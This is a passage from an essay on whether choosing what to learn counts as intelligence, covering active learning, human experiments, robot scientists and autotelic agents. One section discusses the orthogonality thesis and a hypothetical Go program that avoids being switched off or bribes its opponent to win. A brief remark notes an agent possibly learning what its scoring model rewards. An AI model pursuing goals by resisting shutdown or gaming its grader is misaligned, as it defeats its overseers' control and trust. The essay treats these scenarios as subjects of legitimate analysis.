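A stronger demonstration of self-direction would have the model find the problems itself instead of taking them from a list. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quoted an essay predicting that OpenAI would soon present its model as having "research taste". The model would start from one problem in a mathematician's area, then find and work through all the related ones. This would still be a poor test of taste, because a system that does every related problem never has to decide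 which are worth doing.

### Where the rule for choosing comes from

Even if a system chooses well what to learn, a critic can ask where it got its rule for choosing. If a programmer wrote the rule, the choices seem to be indirectly the programmer's. If the system wrote the rule itself, it must have used an earlier rule to do so, and the critic can ask where that one came from. The process must have started with something the system did not choose. On this view, no system ever directs its own learning, so the argument for counting self-direction as intelligence applies to no system.

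This objection applies equally to people. A student who decides to study medicine may have got the idea from an aunt she admires, her confidence from a good biology teacher, and her concern for the sick from evolution.

In his account of evolution, Lee describes the human brain much as the critic describes machines. According to The Next Web, he regards the brain as an agent that works for the genes. The genes lose some control by leaving much of an animal's behaviour to a brain that learns, because the brain may pursue rewards that do nothing for them, as in addiction. They still keep some control, because evolution eliminates brains whose choices stop the genes from being copied.

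If getting goals or rules from outside disqualified a system from directing its own learning, it would disqualify people too, which is another reason to treat self-direction as a matter of degree. A rule such as "practise whatever you got wrong yesterday" leaves the system very little to choose. The system makes more of the choice itself if it can notice that the rule keeps it practising impossible exercises, and replace the rule. The medical student is in a similar position if she realizes in her second year that she mainly wanted to please her aunt, and switches to history. Her love of history also came from outside influences, but she no longer chooses what to study according to her aunt's wishes.

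The regress is a stronger objection to saying that a system's judgement is its own than to saying that the system has an ability. A chess player's talent is real even though she owes it to her genes and her coach, and a system that reliably picks good things to learn likewise has a useful ability, whoever gave it the rule for choosing. Where the rule came from matters more for deciding whom to credit. If the designers foresaw each kind of situation and specified what to do in it, most of the good judgement was theirs. If the system keeps choosing well in situations they never thought of, those judgements are its own, though the designers deserve credit for building a system that can make them.

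### Should intelligence include choosing final goals?

Choosing what to learn usually serves some further goal, as when somebody learns Portuguese to live in Lisbon. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Whether intelligence includes choosing final goals well is a separate question, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it does not.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI could be highly intelligent, because by intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and this skill can serve any goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system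 may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth doing and then want to do it. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom can use Hume's view but does not depend on it, since even if moral beliefs did create desires, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. He also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that such a man could still be excellent at planning, and in that sense highly intelligent.

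The thesis doesn't undermine the argument about learning, because choosing what to learn is normally choosing a means to a goal. The sand-counting AI would have to decide whether to study statistics or image recognition first, and it could decide well or badly. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn more, but to protect their final goals, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. He lists exceptions here too. For instance, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

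This distinction changes the verdict on the tireless multiplier. If its goal is to understand numbers, it is choosing badly and is less intelligent for it. But if its goal is only to produce more products of long numbers, it is choosing quite well, and the objection to its taste is really an objection to its goal. Taste in mathematics seems to involve both forecasts and goals. Predicting that a problem will lead to new methods is a forecast, which can turn out right or wrong, while caring about new methods is a goal. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians who responded to the October release, wrote that the value open problems have "is the value we have given them". If he is right, a model might learn to predict what mathematicians will value, which would be a real intellectual skill, without valuing any of it.

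Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reply that human-like general intelligence includes reflecting on goals. They are criticizing an argument, based on the orthogonality thesis, that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival. They think the thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. They compare it to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders. A general, by contrast, has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

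Their main illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary program whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Those who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so far beyond the game could never conclude that some things are more important than winning it.

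This is a good objection to anyone who imagines a machine that can think about everything except its own goal, but Bostrom's agent does not need that blind spot. It could understand why people think bribery is a dishonourable way to win and still use it, because nothing the agent wants depends on honour. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and answer that anyone who assumes that moral insight can exist without motivation, or that no goal is better than any other, has to defend that assumption. They also point out that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

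The human example shows that an intelligent agent can revise its final goals, but the orthogonality thesis denies only that it must. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that an intelligent agent will probably have hostile goals because it could have them. Humans, the most intelligent animals we know, often question their goals, which is some evidence that intelligent machines would too, though machines may come about in a very different way.

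Choosing final goals is an ability only if an agent can do it well or badly. If some final goals are better than others, an agent could be good at finding them, and Müller and Cannon would have a reason to call this intelligence. If none are, a system that is free to pick its own final goals has no skill at picking them, like the robot arm with its lottery. Even then, it could show some skill in handling the goals it already has. For example, an agent that wants both to win every game and to keep its friends can notice that the two conflict, work out how often, and decide which it would rather give up.

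## Choosing data: active learning and its limits

For some simple problems, mathematicians can calculate how much more a learner gains from choosing its own data than from receiving data at random. Most of this work is about active learning, in which the system picks the examples to be labelled. Settles (2009) explains in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that unlabelled examples are often abundant while labels are slow or difficult to get. Speech recordings cost very little, for instance, but somebody has to listen to them and mark where each sound begins and ends.

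### Finding a cut-off on a line

A potter wants to find the kiln setting at which a glaze turns from dull to glossy. Settings run from 0 to 1, and she wants the answer to within 0.001. Each test firing shows only whether the setting she tried is above or below the cut-off.

If the potter picks settings at random, she needs on the order of 1,000 firings to narrow the gap between the hottest dull pot and the coolest glossy one to about 0.001. She learns nothing from most of these firings. Once she knows that 0.4 gives a dull pot and 0.5 a glossy one, nine out of ten random settings fall outside that range, so she could already have predicted their results.

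If she chooses each setting after seeing the last result, about 10 firings are enough. She starts at 0.5. If that pot is glossy, the cut-off must be lower, so she tries 0.25 next. Each firing halves the range in which the cut-off can lie, so after 10 firings that range is 1/1,024 of the scale.

In general, if ε is the error she will accept, the numbers of labels grow roughly as

$$n_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad n_{\text{chosen}} \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

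Reaching an error of one in a million takes a million random labels or 20 chosen ones, as Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning*. Each further decimal place requires ten times as many random labels but only three or four more chosen ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses the cut-off as its standard example of what active learning can do.

This gain requires hardly any judgement from the learner. A programmer can write the halving rule in a few lines, and it works for any cut-off. A system can therefore become far more efficient by choosing its data while people still directly decide how it chooses.

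### When choosing saves little

Suppose instead that the glaze turns glossy only within a narrow band of settings, 0.001 wide, and stays dull on both sides of it. Dasgupta (2005) proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that choosing which settings to test hardly helps with problems of this kind. The band could be in about a thousand places, and a dull pot rules out only one of them. The potter has to test about 500 settings for an even chance of finding the band, however cleverly she chooses them.

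A wide band is much easier to find. If it covers a fifth of the scale, she can expect to hit it after about five random firings, and can then find both edges by repeatedly halving the remaining range. Choosing data helps a great deal with measuring something precisely once the learner has found it, but may not help with finding it.

The supply of unlabelled examples matters too. Dasgupta considers straight lines that divide points on a circle into positive and negative. A line that cuts off only a sliver of the circle is as hard to find as a narrow band. The problem becomes easy if the data include a few points from a second circle, which these same lines cut in half. The learner can find the cuts in the second circle by repeatedly halving the possibilities, then use them to work out where to look on the first. But it needs enough unlabelled data to include some of these rare points.

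If the potter mistakes one dull pot for a glossy one, plain halving discards the part of the scale that contains the cut-off, and she never returns to it. *Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that adjusts the probabilities of the possible cut-offs after each label instead of ruling any out. Suppose one label in five is wrong, and the first pot, fired at 0.5, looks glossy. The cut-off now has an 80% chance of being below 0.5 and a 20% chance of being above it. The next firing should be at 0.3125, because the cut-off is equally likely to be on either side of that point. The error still shrinks exponentially, though more slowly than with perfect labels.

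The remedy works because every label has the same fairly good chance of being right. If some labels are nearly coin tosses, a learner may need a great many of them to tell which answer is more likely. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proves a limit for such cases. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule, let ε be how close to that rate the learner has to come, and let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. For almost any set of rules, there are data on which the number of labels must be at least of the order of

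$$n_{\text{chosen}} \gtrsim \frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad n_{\text{random}} \gtrsim \frac{d\,\nu}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time and the learner has to come within one percentage point of it, these limits are 100d labels with choosing and 1,000d without. Choosing could still save nine labels out of ten, but the ratio stays at ten however much precision the learner needs, whereas in the potter's original problem it grows without bound as the required precision increases.

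### Rules for picking the next example

Uncertainty sampling is the most direct substitute for trying the middle example when the data, such as photographs or molecules, can't be arranged along a line. The system fits a model to the labels it has, requests a label for the example whose predicted label is least certain, and repeats the process. That example is usually the one closest to the boundary between two categories.

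Another rule is to keep a committee of models that all fit the labels so far and request a label where they disagree. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, compare this to the crucial experiments by which scientists decide between rival theories. In the simplest version, examples arrive one at a time, and the system requests a label whenever any two models that still fit the labels disagree. This version doesn't search for the best example to label, but Dasgupta's survey shows that on a wide range of problems with perfect labels, the number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

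A third approach calculates how much the system can expect to learn from each question. Nelson and Movellan (2000) used this quantity, the expected information gain, to analyse the questions people asked while learning a concept. For a question x, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(r) - \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, H(r \mid x, y)$$

Here r is the unknown rule, y is a possible answer, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If eight cut-offs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A question that separates four of them from the other four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A question that separates one from the other seven gains 0.54 bits on average. With a thousand possible narrow bands, testing any one gains about 0.01 bits, which is why the potter had no informative first test to choose.

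Gains on real data can be modest. In *Stable AGN/SFG classification with minimal labels* (2026), astronomers trained a program to tell galaxies with an active black hole at the centre from galaxies that are forming stars. They gave it 100 labels and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program averaged 0.928 when it selected galaxies whose classification was uncertain for labelling, and 0.899 when the galaxies were chosen at random. The gap was wider between the worst runs, which scored 0.914 with selected galaxies and 0.869 with random ones.

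The most informative example for a machine may be the hardest for a person to label. Gureckis and Markant describe a system from 1992 that learned to read handwritten digits by drawing new ones and having a person label them. It soon drew shapes halfway between a 3 and an 8, which the person labeled inconsistently, and the inconsistent labels interfered with the system's learning.

### Sampling bias

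A system that picks its own examples ends up with an unrepresentative collection, which can lead it to a wrong conclusion that more data will not correct. Dasgupta's survey illustrates this with examples in four groups along a line. The large groups at the two ends make up 90% of the data, with the left one negative and the right one positive. Between them are two small groups of 5% each. The small group on the left is entirely positive. The other is near the centre, and is negative in its left half and positive in its right half.

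Suppose the data lie along a line in two large groups and two small ones, with one of the small groups midway between the large ones. A small random sample will probably come only from the large groups. A learner that uses uncertainty sampling then draws its first boundary through the central group, requests labels only for examples near that boundary, and settles in the middle of the group. It classifies the other small group as negative with such high confidence that it never requests labels there, so it gets that whole 5% of the data wrong even with unlimited labels. A boundary further left would have got only 2.5% wrong.

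One remedy is to keep every rule that could still be the best, instead of a single favourite. After the first sample, the boundary could be anywhere between the two large groups, so the possible rules classify the neglected group differently, and the learner requests some labels from it. *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning* describes another remedy, which is to select examples partly at random and correct for this afterwards. The system is more likely to pick examples that would better distinguish between the best rules. An example that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times in training, to represent the similar ones that the system skipped.

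Neither remedy helps if the right rule is not among those the system can consider. Gureckis and Markant describe the resulting loop, in which a wrong initial hypothesis leads the system to gather biased data that then fail to correct it. They compare this loop to confirmation bias in people.

### People who choose their own examples

Castro and colleagues gave 33 university students a version of the potter's problem. The students saw pictures of alien eggs that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth ones usually hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the usual result changed from snakes to birds. Fourteen students chose which egg to hatch next and 13 saw random eggs. Each student completed five sessions of 45 eggs, with a different share of misleading results in each.

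When few results were misleading, students who chose their eggs guessed better throughout the session than those who saw random ones. The choosing group's error also shrank exponentially, as the theory predicts, but much more slowly than it could have. The table shows the number of eggs needed to halve the error, calculated from the rates Castro and colleagues measured, and compares it with what a good algorithm can guarantee.

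| Misleading results | Eggs to halve the error, students who chose | Eggs to halve the error, guaranteed by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 17 | 4 |
| 10% | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 23 | 13 |
| 40% | about 140 | about 140 |

When 40% of the results were misleading, the students who chose their own eggs did no better than those who saw random ones. The last row gives only the algorithm's worst-case performance, so it doesn't show that nobody could have done better. The remaining six students watched eggs that such an algorithm had picked, and they guessed the boundary much more accurately when noise was high. Almost all of them had noticed that the algorithm's choices were closing in on the answer, and copied its latest egg. The algorithm could therefore still find the boundary by choosing well, but the students who copied it probably learned to trust the computer rather than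 to tell the eggs apart.

People who choose their own data might learn more because they get better data or because choosing makes them think harder. Psychologists separate these explanations with a yoked design, in which a second learner passively receives the same data that the first one chose. Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, used this design with 180 students. The students learned which of two television channels a loop-shaped antenna would receive, based on its size, its angle or both. One group designed the antennas they wanted to test, another saw random antennas, and the yoked group saw the antennas the first group had designed.

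The students who designed antennas classified new ones more accurately than either of the other groups. The yoked students saw the same antennas as the designers but did no better than students who saw random ones. Among the students who designed antennas, those whose designs lay closer to the true boundary scored higher. The yoked students who saw these well-placed designs did not score higher than other yoked students.

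Markant and Gureckis explain this by saying that learners choose examples to test their own guess, and an example that tests one person's guess may be useless to someone with a different one. If so, a teacher who picks data for a student has to know what the student currently believes. But the yoked design leaves other explanations open. In their 2012 review, Gureckis and Markant warn that yoked learners may be less engaged, be distracted by the lack of control, or need a moment to catch up with each new example.

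Choosing data does not always help people learn. In a later experiment, Markant and Gureckis (2014, *Is it better to select or to receive?*) compared people who chose their data with people who were given it. According to Markant (2016, *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning*), choosing raised accuracy when the rule depended on one feature, such as size, but not when it combined two. Most people in the two-feature task answered as if only one feature mattered, whether or not they chose their data.

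The evidence on two-feature rules is mixed, since the 2010 experiment found an advantage for choosing there too. MacDonald and Frank (2016) also found one when they repeated the antenna task online in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* The length of the experiments may partly explain the difference in results. MacDonald and Frank stopped their two-feature task after 32 training examples, and in 2010 the advantage on that task appeared early and then shrank. The advantage for one-feature rules looks solid, since MacDonald and Frank's direct replication found a larger one than the original experiment did (0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47).

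Markant's 2016 experiments suggest that people choose good examples when they are already considering the right kind of rule, and that choosing sometimes fails because they are not. In the first experiment, all 112 people chose their own examples. Some learned about dials, which vary in size and angle, and others about rectangles, which vary in height and width. People tend to consider one-feature rules for dials, because size and angle are hard to combine, and two-feature rules for rectangles, because height and width are easy to compare. They averaged 94% on one-feature rules and 71% on two-feature rules with dials, but 81% and 88% with rectangles. A second experiment, about how much fertilizer and chemical to put on a field, found a similar pattern. People who are not considering the right kind of rule have much the same trouble as a machine whose model cannot represent the answer.

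Some instruction before active learning can help. MacDonald and Frank had one group receive random antennas and then design their own, while another group did the reverse. The group that received antennas first improved more and later designed more informative ones, though the benefit was smaller for rules that involved two features.

A teacher's choice of examples can also give the learner information that the learner's own choices cannot. Gureckis and Markant describe a study in which children learned a new word from four objects. When a teacher had picked the objects, the children applied the word only to nearly identical things, but they applied it more widely when they had picked the same objects themselves. The children seem to have assumed that a teacher who knew the word would have shown them more varied objects if it had a broader meaning.

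Very young children may gain nothing from choosing. The infants described earlier learned names equally well whether or not they chose the objects, and toddlers in *Word learning from a tablet app* did better when the app chose for them. That study used a yoked design, so each pair of toddlers heard the same words in the same order for the same length of time. Choosing may take up attention that a toddler needs for remembering the word, which would not be a problem for a computer program.

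### The robot scientist

Laboratory experiments are expensive, so choosing them well can save money. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes an early system that chose and ran its own experiments. Its task was to find out which genes control which steps in how baker's yeast makes a group of amino acids. A strain with one gene missing may fail to grow because it can no longer make some nutrient. Testing which compounds restore growth when added to its food shows which step the gene controls.

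The robot kept a list of the hypotheses that still fitted its results, picked the next experiment, ran it and updated the list. Its developers compared this with picking experiments at random and with always picking the cheapest one left. The robot's choices cost 100 times less than random ones and 3 times less than cheapest-first. Cheapest-first was therefore already about 33 times cheaper than random choice, without any reasoning about hypotheses. The remaining factor of three is a better estimate of what the robot gained by working out which experiments would be informative.

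The system was also competitive with people at choosing experiments. The comparison began with nine graduate computer scientists, according to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Expert yeast biologists might have been harder to match.

People still made many of the decisions. They built the logical model of genes, proteins and chemical reactions from which the robot drew its hypotheses. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the work as a "rediscovery task" in which the team allowed at most five rounds of experiments, or ten days, because simulations had shown that this was enough for most of the genes. In Innovations Report's *World’s first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab* (2004), project leader Ross King said that the robot designed experiments and interpreted data "under our supervision", and that the problems his team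 had set were relatively simple.

*The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that a later robot, Adam, generated its own hypotheses about what yeast genes do and tested them in an automated laboratory. The researchers then confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. Adam had more freedom than a system that only picks examples to be labelled, because it also produced the hypotheses it tested.

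Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller that would take over engineers' decisions about training, and they count active learning among the isolated parts of it that already exist. Choosing data leaves much of that job undone, as the robot scientist shows. The robot compared experiments by their cost and by what they would reveal about the genes it had to study. It could do the same research for a hundredth of the cost of random experiments, but its developers still chose what it should learn.

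## Choosing goals: curiosity and self-made curricula

Unlike the robot scientist, an autotelic agent sets its own goals and so decides what to learn. Most of the goals it could set would waste its time because they are trivial, impossible, or beyond its current skills.

### How an autotelic agent works

Colas and colleagues describe the training of an autotelic agent as a loop. For a simulated robot arm next to a block on a table, the loop could run like this:

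1. The agent observes where the arm and the block are.
2. It samples a goal, such as having the block 30 cm further left. The program stores the goal as a few numbers, the coordinates of the target.
3. It acts for a while and records what happens. Its policy takes both the situation and the goal as input, so a single network can pursue many goals.
4. It relabels some of its records. If the block moved only 10 cm, the attempt failed, but it is still a good example of how to move a block 10 cm.
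5. It scores each record against the goal now attached to it.
6. It adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning.
7. It updates how it represents goals, how it scores them and how often it samples each one.

A common scoring rule for step 5 is

$$R(s \mid z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s),\, z) < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s is the situation, φ(s) is the part of it that matters (the block's position), z is the target, D is the distance between φ(s) and z, and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the reward is 1 if the block is 1 cm from the target and 0 if it is 3 cm away.

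Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it samples its own goals, even if engineers wrote the scoring rule and decided which goals are possible. This definition is broad enough to include a robot arm that picks target positions at random. More advanced agents also learn how to represent goals, which goals are valid, and how to tell when they have reached one.

### Signals of what is worth practising

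Researchers have tried several internal signals to guide an agent's choice of goals. One is novelty, which measures how rarely the agent has encountered something. If a block has ended up on the left of a table 90 times and on the right 10 times, an agent that seeks novelty will favour targets on the right.

Prediction error measures how far the agent's expectations were from what happened. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a way to use it in training language models. One network learns to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar actions and improve as those actions recur, so a larger error indicates a less familiar action. When the language model fails at its task, it receives this error as a bonus reward, which encourages it to try something new.

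Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's performance on a task. Performance can mean how well the agent predicts what will happen, or its competence, which is how well it reaches a goal.

Empowerment measures how much the agent's choices determine what happens. In the methods that Colas and colleagues review, it is the mutual information between the goal Z that the agent selects and the situation S that it experiences:

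$$I(Z, S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

H is uncertainty in bits, as in the formula for information gain. Suppose an agent picks one of four skills at random, so H(Z) is 2 bits. If each skill takes the agent to a different room, knowing the room leaves no uncertainty about which skill it used, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four skills lead to the same room, its empowerment is zero.

### The noisy television

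An agent that seeks prediction error can get stuck in front of a television showing static. Suppose each point on the screen is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. The room also contains a toy car, and the agent's error in predicting how the car moves starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.05 with practice. The static always produces a larger error than the car, so the agent keeps watching the static and learns nothing.

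An agent rewarded for learning progress would leave the television. Its error on the static never falls, so it gets no reward there, while learning to predict the car gives it a total reward of 0.15. Once its predictions of the car can't improve any further, that reward stops and the agent moves on to something else.

The same problem arises with goals. In the table, task A is predicting a coin toss, task B is stacking two blocks, and task C is a skill the agent has partly forgotten.

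| Task | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Absolute learning progress | Progress × (1 − current success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.0975 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Many systems choose goals of intermediate difficulty. Such a system would pick A, which has a success rate of 50%. An agent that follows learning progress picks B. If it measures progress as absolute change, it also returns to C, where its performance is getting worse. Colas and colleagues mention a variant, shown in the last column, that gives more weight to goals the agent is still bad at.

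The table uses exact success rates, but an agent has to estimate them. If it estimates each rate from 20 attempts, the two estimates for the coin toss will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance, which is nearly as large as B's real improvement. With 500 attempts per estimate, the average difference would be about 2.5 points, but that many attempts at each goal would be impractical for an agent with thousands of possible goals.

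Learning progress also doesn't distinguish impossible goals from difficult ones the agent has not yet reached, because the success rate stays at zero for both. Agents that use learning progress to choose goals therefore usually pick some at random.

### Robots, changing terrain and Minecraft

Colas and colleagues trace the use of learning progress in machines to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the early 1990s proposed rewarding machines for improving their predictions. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who study robots that develop as children do, took up the idea in the 2000s, and in 2007 they suggested rewarding gains in competence instead. Physical robots that use learning progress to choose their goals have since learned to use tools in a few dozen hours. This is fast for a physical robot, but the speed alone does not show how much the choice of goals contributed.

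*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes POET, a 2019 system that changes the environment instead of picking goals within it. POET trains a population of agents, each paired with its own simulated terrain. It makes small random changes to the terrains, looks for challenging versions, and occasionally moves an agent to a different terrain. Some agents learned to cross terrain that agents trained directly on it could not. The self-made curriculum therefore worked better than training directly on the target terrain, but this comparison did not test whether a random sequence of terrains would also have worked.

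Voyager (2023) let a language model choose what to attempt in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. When code the model had written for a task worked, Voyager stored it in a library for use in harder tasks. Voyager progressed through the game's sequence of tools without any change to the model's weights. Hughes and colleagues present it as an early example of self-improvement built on a language model, but they do not separate the effect of the self-chosen tasks from that of the library.

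### Comparisons with random and assigned goals

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *MAGELLAN*, training a small language model in a text game with 25,000 goals. The goals included grasping objects and growing plants, herbivores and carnivores. Eighty per cent were impossible, often for reasons that were not obvious. For example, an agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it must grow plants first and plants need water. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing carnivores. In 500,000 attempts, an agent that chose goals at random would make about 400,000 attempts at impossible goals and 500 at growing carnivores.

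The MAGELLAN agent predicted its own learning progress. A second copy of its language model read each goal and estimated the agent's chance of success. The agent practised a goal more often when this estimate differed from that of an older version of the predictor. The predictor learned which goals were alike, so practice on one goal also improved its estimates for similar ones, and it did not need hundreds of attempts at each.

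This agent reached at least 90% success in every category. Agents that chose goals at random fell well short of that, and agents that tracked learning progress separately for each goal didn't reach it either. Another agent learned even faster because experts had sorted its goals into groups, with all the impossible ones together.

The order of goals made much less difference in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026). Its agent, AgentOWL, learned a list of goals in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It mastered 18.0 goals on average when people put them in order of difficulty, 16.3 when a language model ordered them, and 16.7 when the order was random. With three runs for each, the language model's order was indistinguishable from a random one. AgentOWL also took turns among the goals, so a bad order could not delay it for long. People had already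 chosen the goals on the list, whereas most of MAGELLAN's goals were useless, so good judgement about goals probably mattered more for MAGELLAN.

How an agent prioritizes its goals can matter even when the goals are sensible. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a language model that set goals for an agent in the survival game Craftax-Classic and weighted them by importance. Without the weights, the system explored far less efficiently and did not make collecting a diamond a goal until 9 million steps into a 10-million-step run.

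*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) measures the difficulty of a goal by how well the agent does after some practice. Suppose an agent gets ten tries at a goal, and only the last two count. If it fails the first eight and succeeds in one of the last two, the goal has a difficulty of 0.5, although the agent succeeded in only 10% of its tries. One network searches for hard goals, another predicts their difficulty, and the agent trains on those in the middle range. On new tasks in a grid world of rooms and objects, agents trained this way beat those that learned from scratch, those trained with a method based on empowerment, and those trained on other curricula. The measure may still favour goals that the agent reaches half the time by luck.

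Choosing goals independently can be a handicap when agents must cooperate. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a door that opens only when two agents each bring a key. If each agent picks one of 100 goals at random, they will pick the same one only 1% of the time. Agents that chose their goals independently failed to master all the goals. When one agent chose a goal and sent a signal that the other learned to interpret, they did as well as pairs whose goals a central program had matched.

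### Language models without a task

Large language models start with a lot of knowledge about what people find worth doing, so they may need less help choosing goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 13 copies of an agent on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and a file described it as curious and easily bored. The copies stacked blocks, climbed hills, drew shapes on the ground and bowled with a rock. The model's weights stayed the same, so each copy could learn only by writing notes to itself.

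Each agent then had an hour for each of four set tasks, as did 13 agents with no notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the agents without notes. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the agents without notes, but their tallest towers were no taller. The island began with only enough blocks for two towers, but most of the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced more blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its typical result fell from six towers to two.

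Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the island's designers had not known. But some of the agents' notes were wrong. One agent wrote that stacking blocks by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into place. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this advice. Another agent never learned to jump onto a platform and spent 25 sessions in a row laying out shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat. It might have learned to make the jump if a person had told it to reach the summit.

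The experiment shows that 30 hours of self-chosen activity can be better preparation than none. It does not show that the agents chose well, because no group spent the 30 hours on random or assigned goals.

Earlier models did not choose goals well on their own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that an agent told to generate its own tasks kept repeating them, depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, and did not identify what was worth remembering. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either stuck to the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike.

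Newer models may have less trouble. Cloos and colleagues had a language model rate how play-like each agent's activities were, and agents running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as those running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. But the ratings covered behaviors such as inventing rules and varying an activity, which an agent can do without learning much.

### Practice in generated worlds

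SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a way for it to improve at games it had never played, without human demonstrations. One copy of Google's Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable from where the agent is. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

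The team tried this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. In the first experiment, the agent practiced a fixed set of tasks. It succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them at first and all of them by the end, with a higher average score than experienced human players. Gemini scored both the training and the final results, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what Gemini rewards.

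In the second experiment, Gemini proposed the tasks. The researchers told it to focus on skills that matter for progress in the game, and it had information about the agent's weaknesses. The agent had trouble with the crafting menu and learned to use it after Gemini assigned more practice. When people instructed the trained agent to work through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This progress is better evidence of real skill because it does not depend on Gemini's scores. But the original had received no extra training, so a list of tasks written by people might have worked just as well.

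The SIMA Team also had the agent practise in worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated in real time. The agent trained on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores on these tasks often rose by 25 points or more, and it improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. A model that can generate any number of worlds removes one limit on what an agent can practise, but the agent didn't choose its own goals in this experiment.

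SIMA 2 sets its own goals in ASKA only if the Gemini model that gives it tasks counts as part of the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that many ordinary systems likewise become autotelic, meaning that they set their own goals, once the mechanism that samples goals is counted as part of the agent.

### Who designs the goals and the curiosity

A critic can object that people still design both the set of possible goals and the signal that makes some of them interesting. For *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote 256 goals for the full version of Craftax, and a language model helped decide which to practise. Pappalardo's agents found their own goals, but in the standard set-up a goal was a count of each type of object in the grid, so an agent could not set itself the goal of moving a ball to another corner, which would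 leave the counts unchanged.

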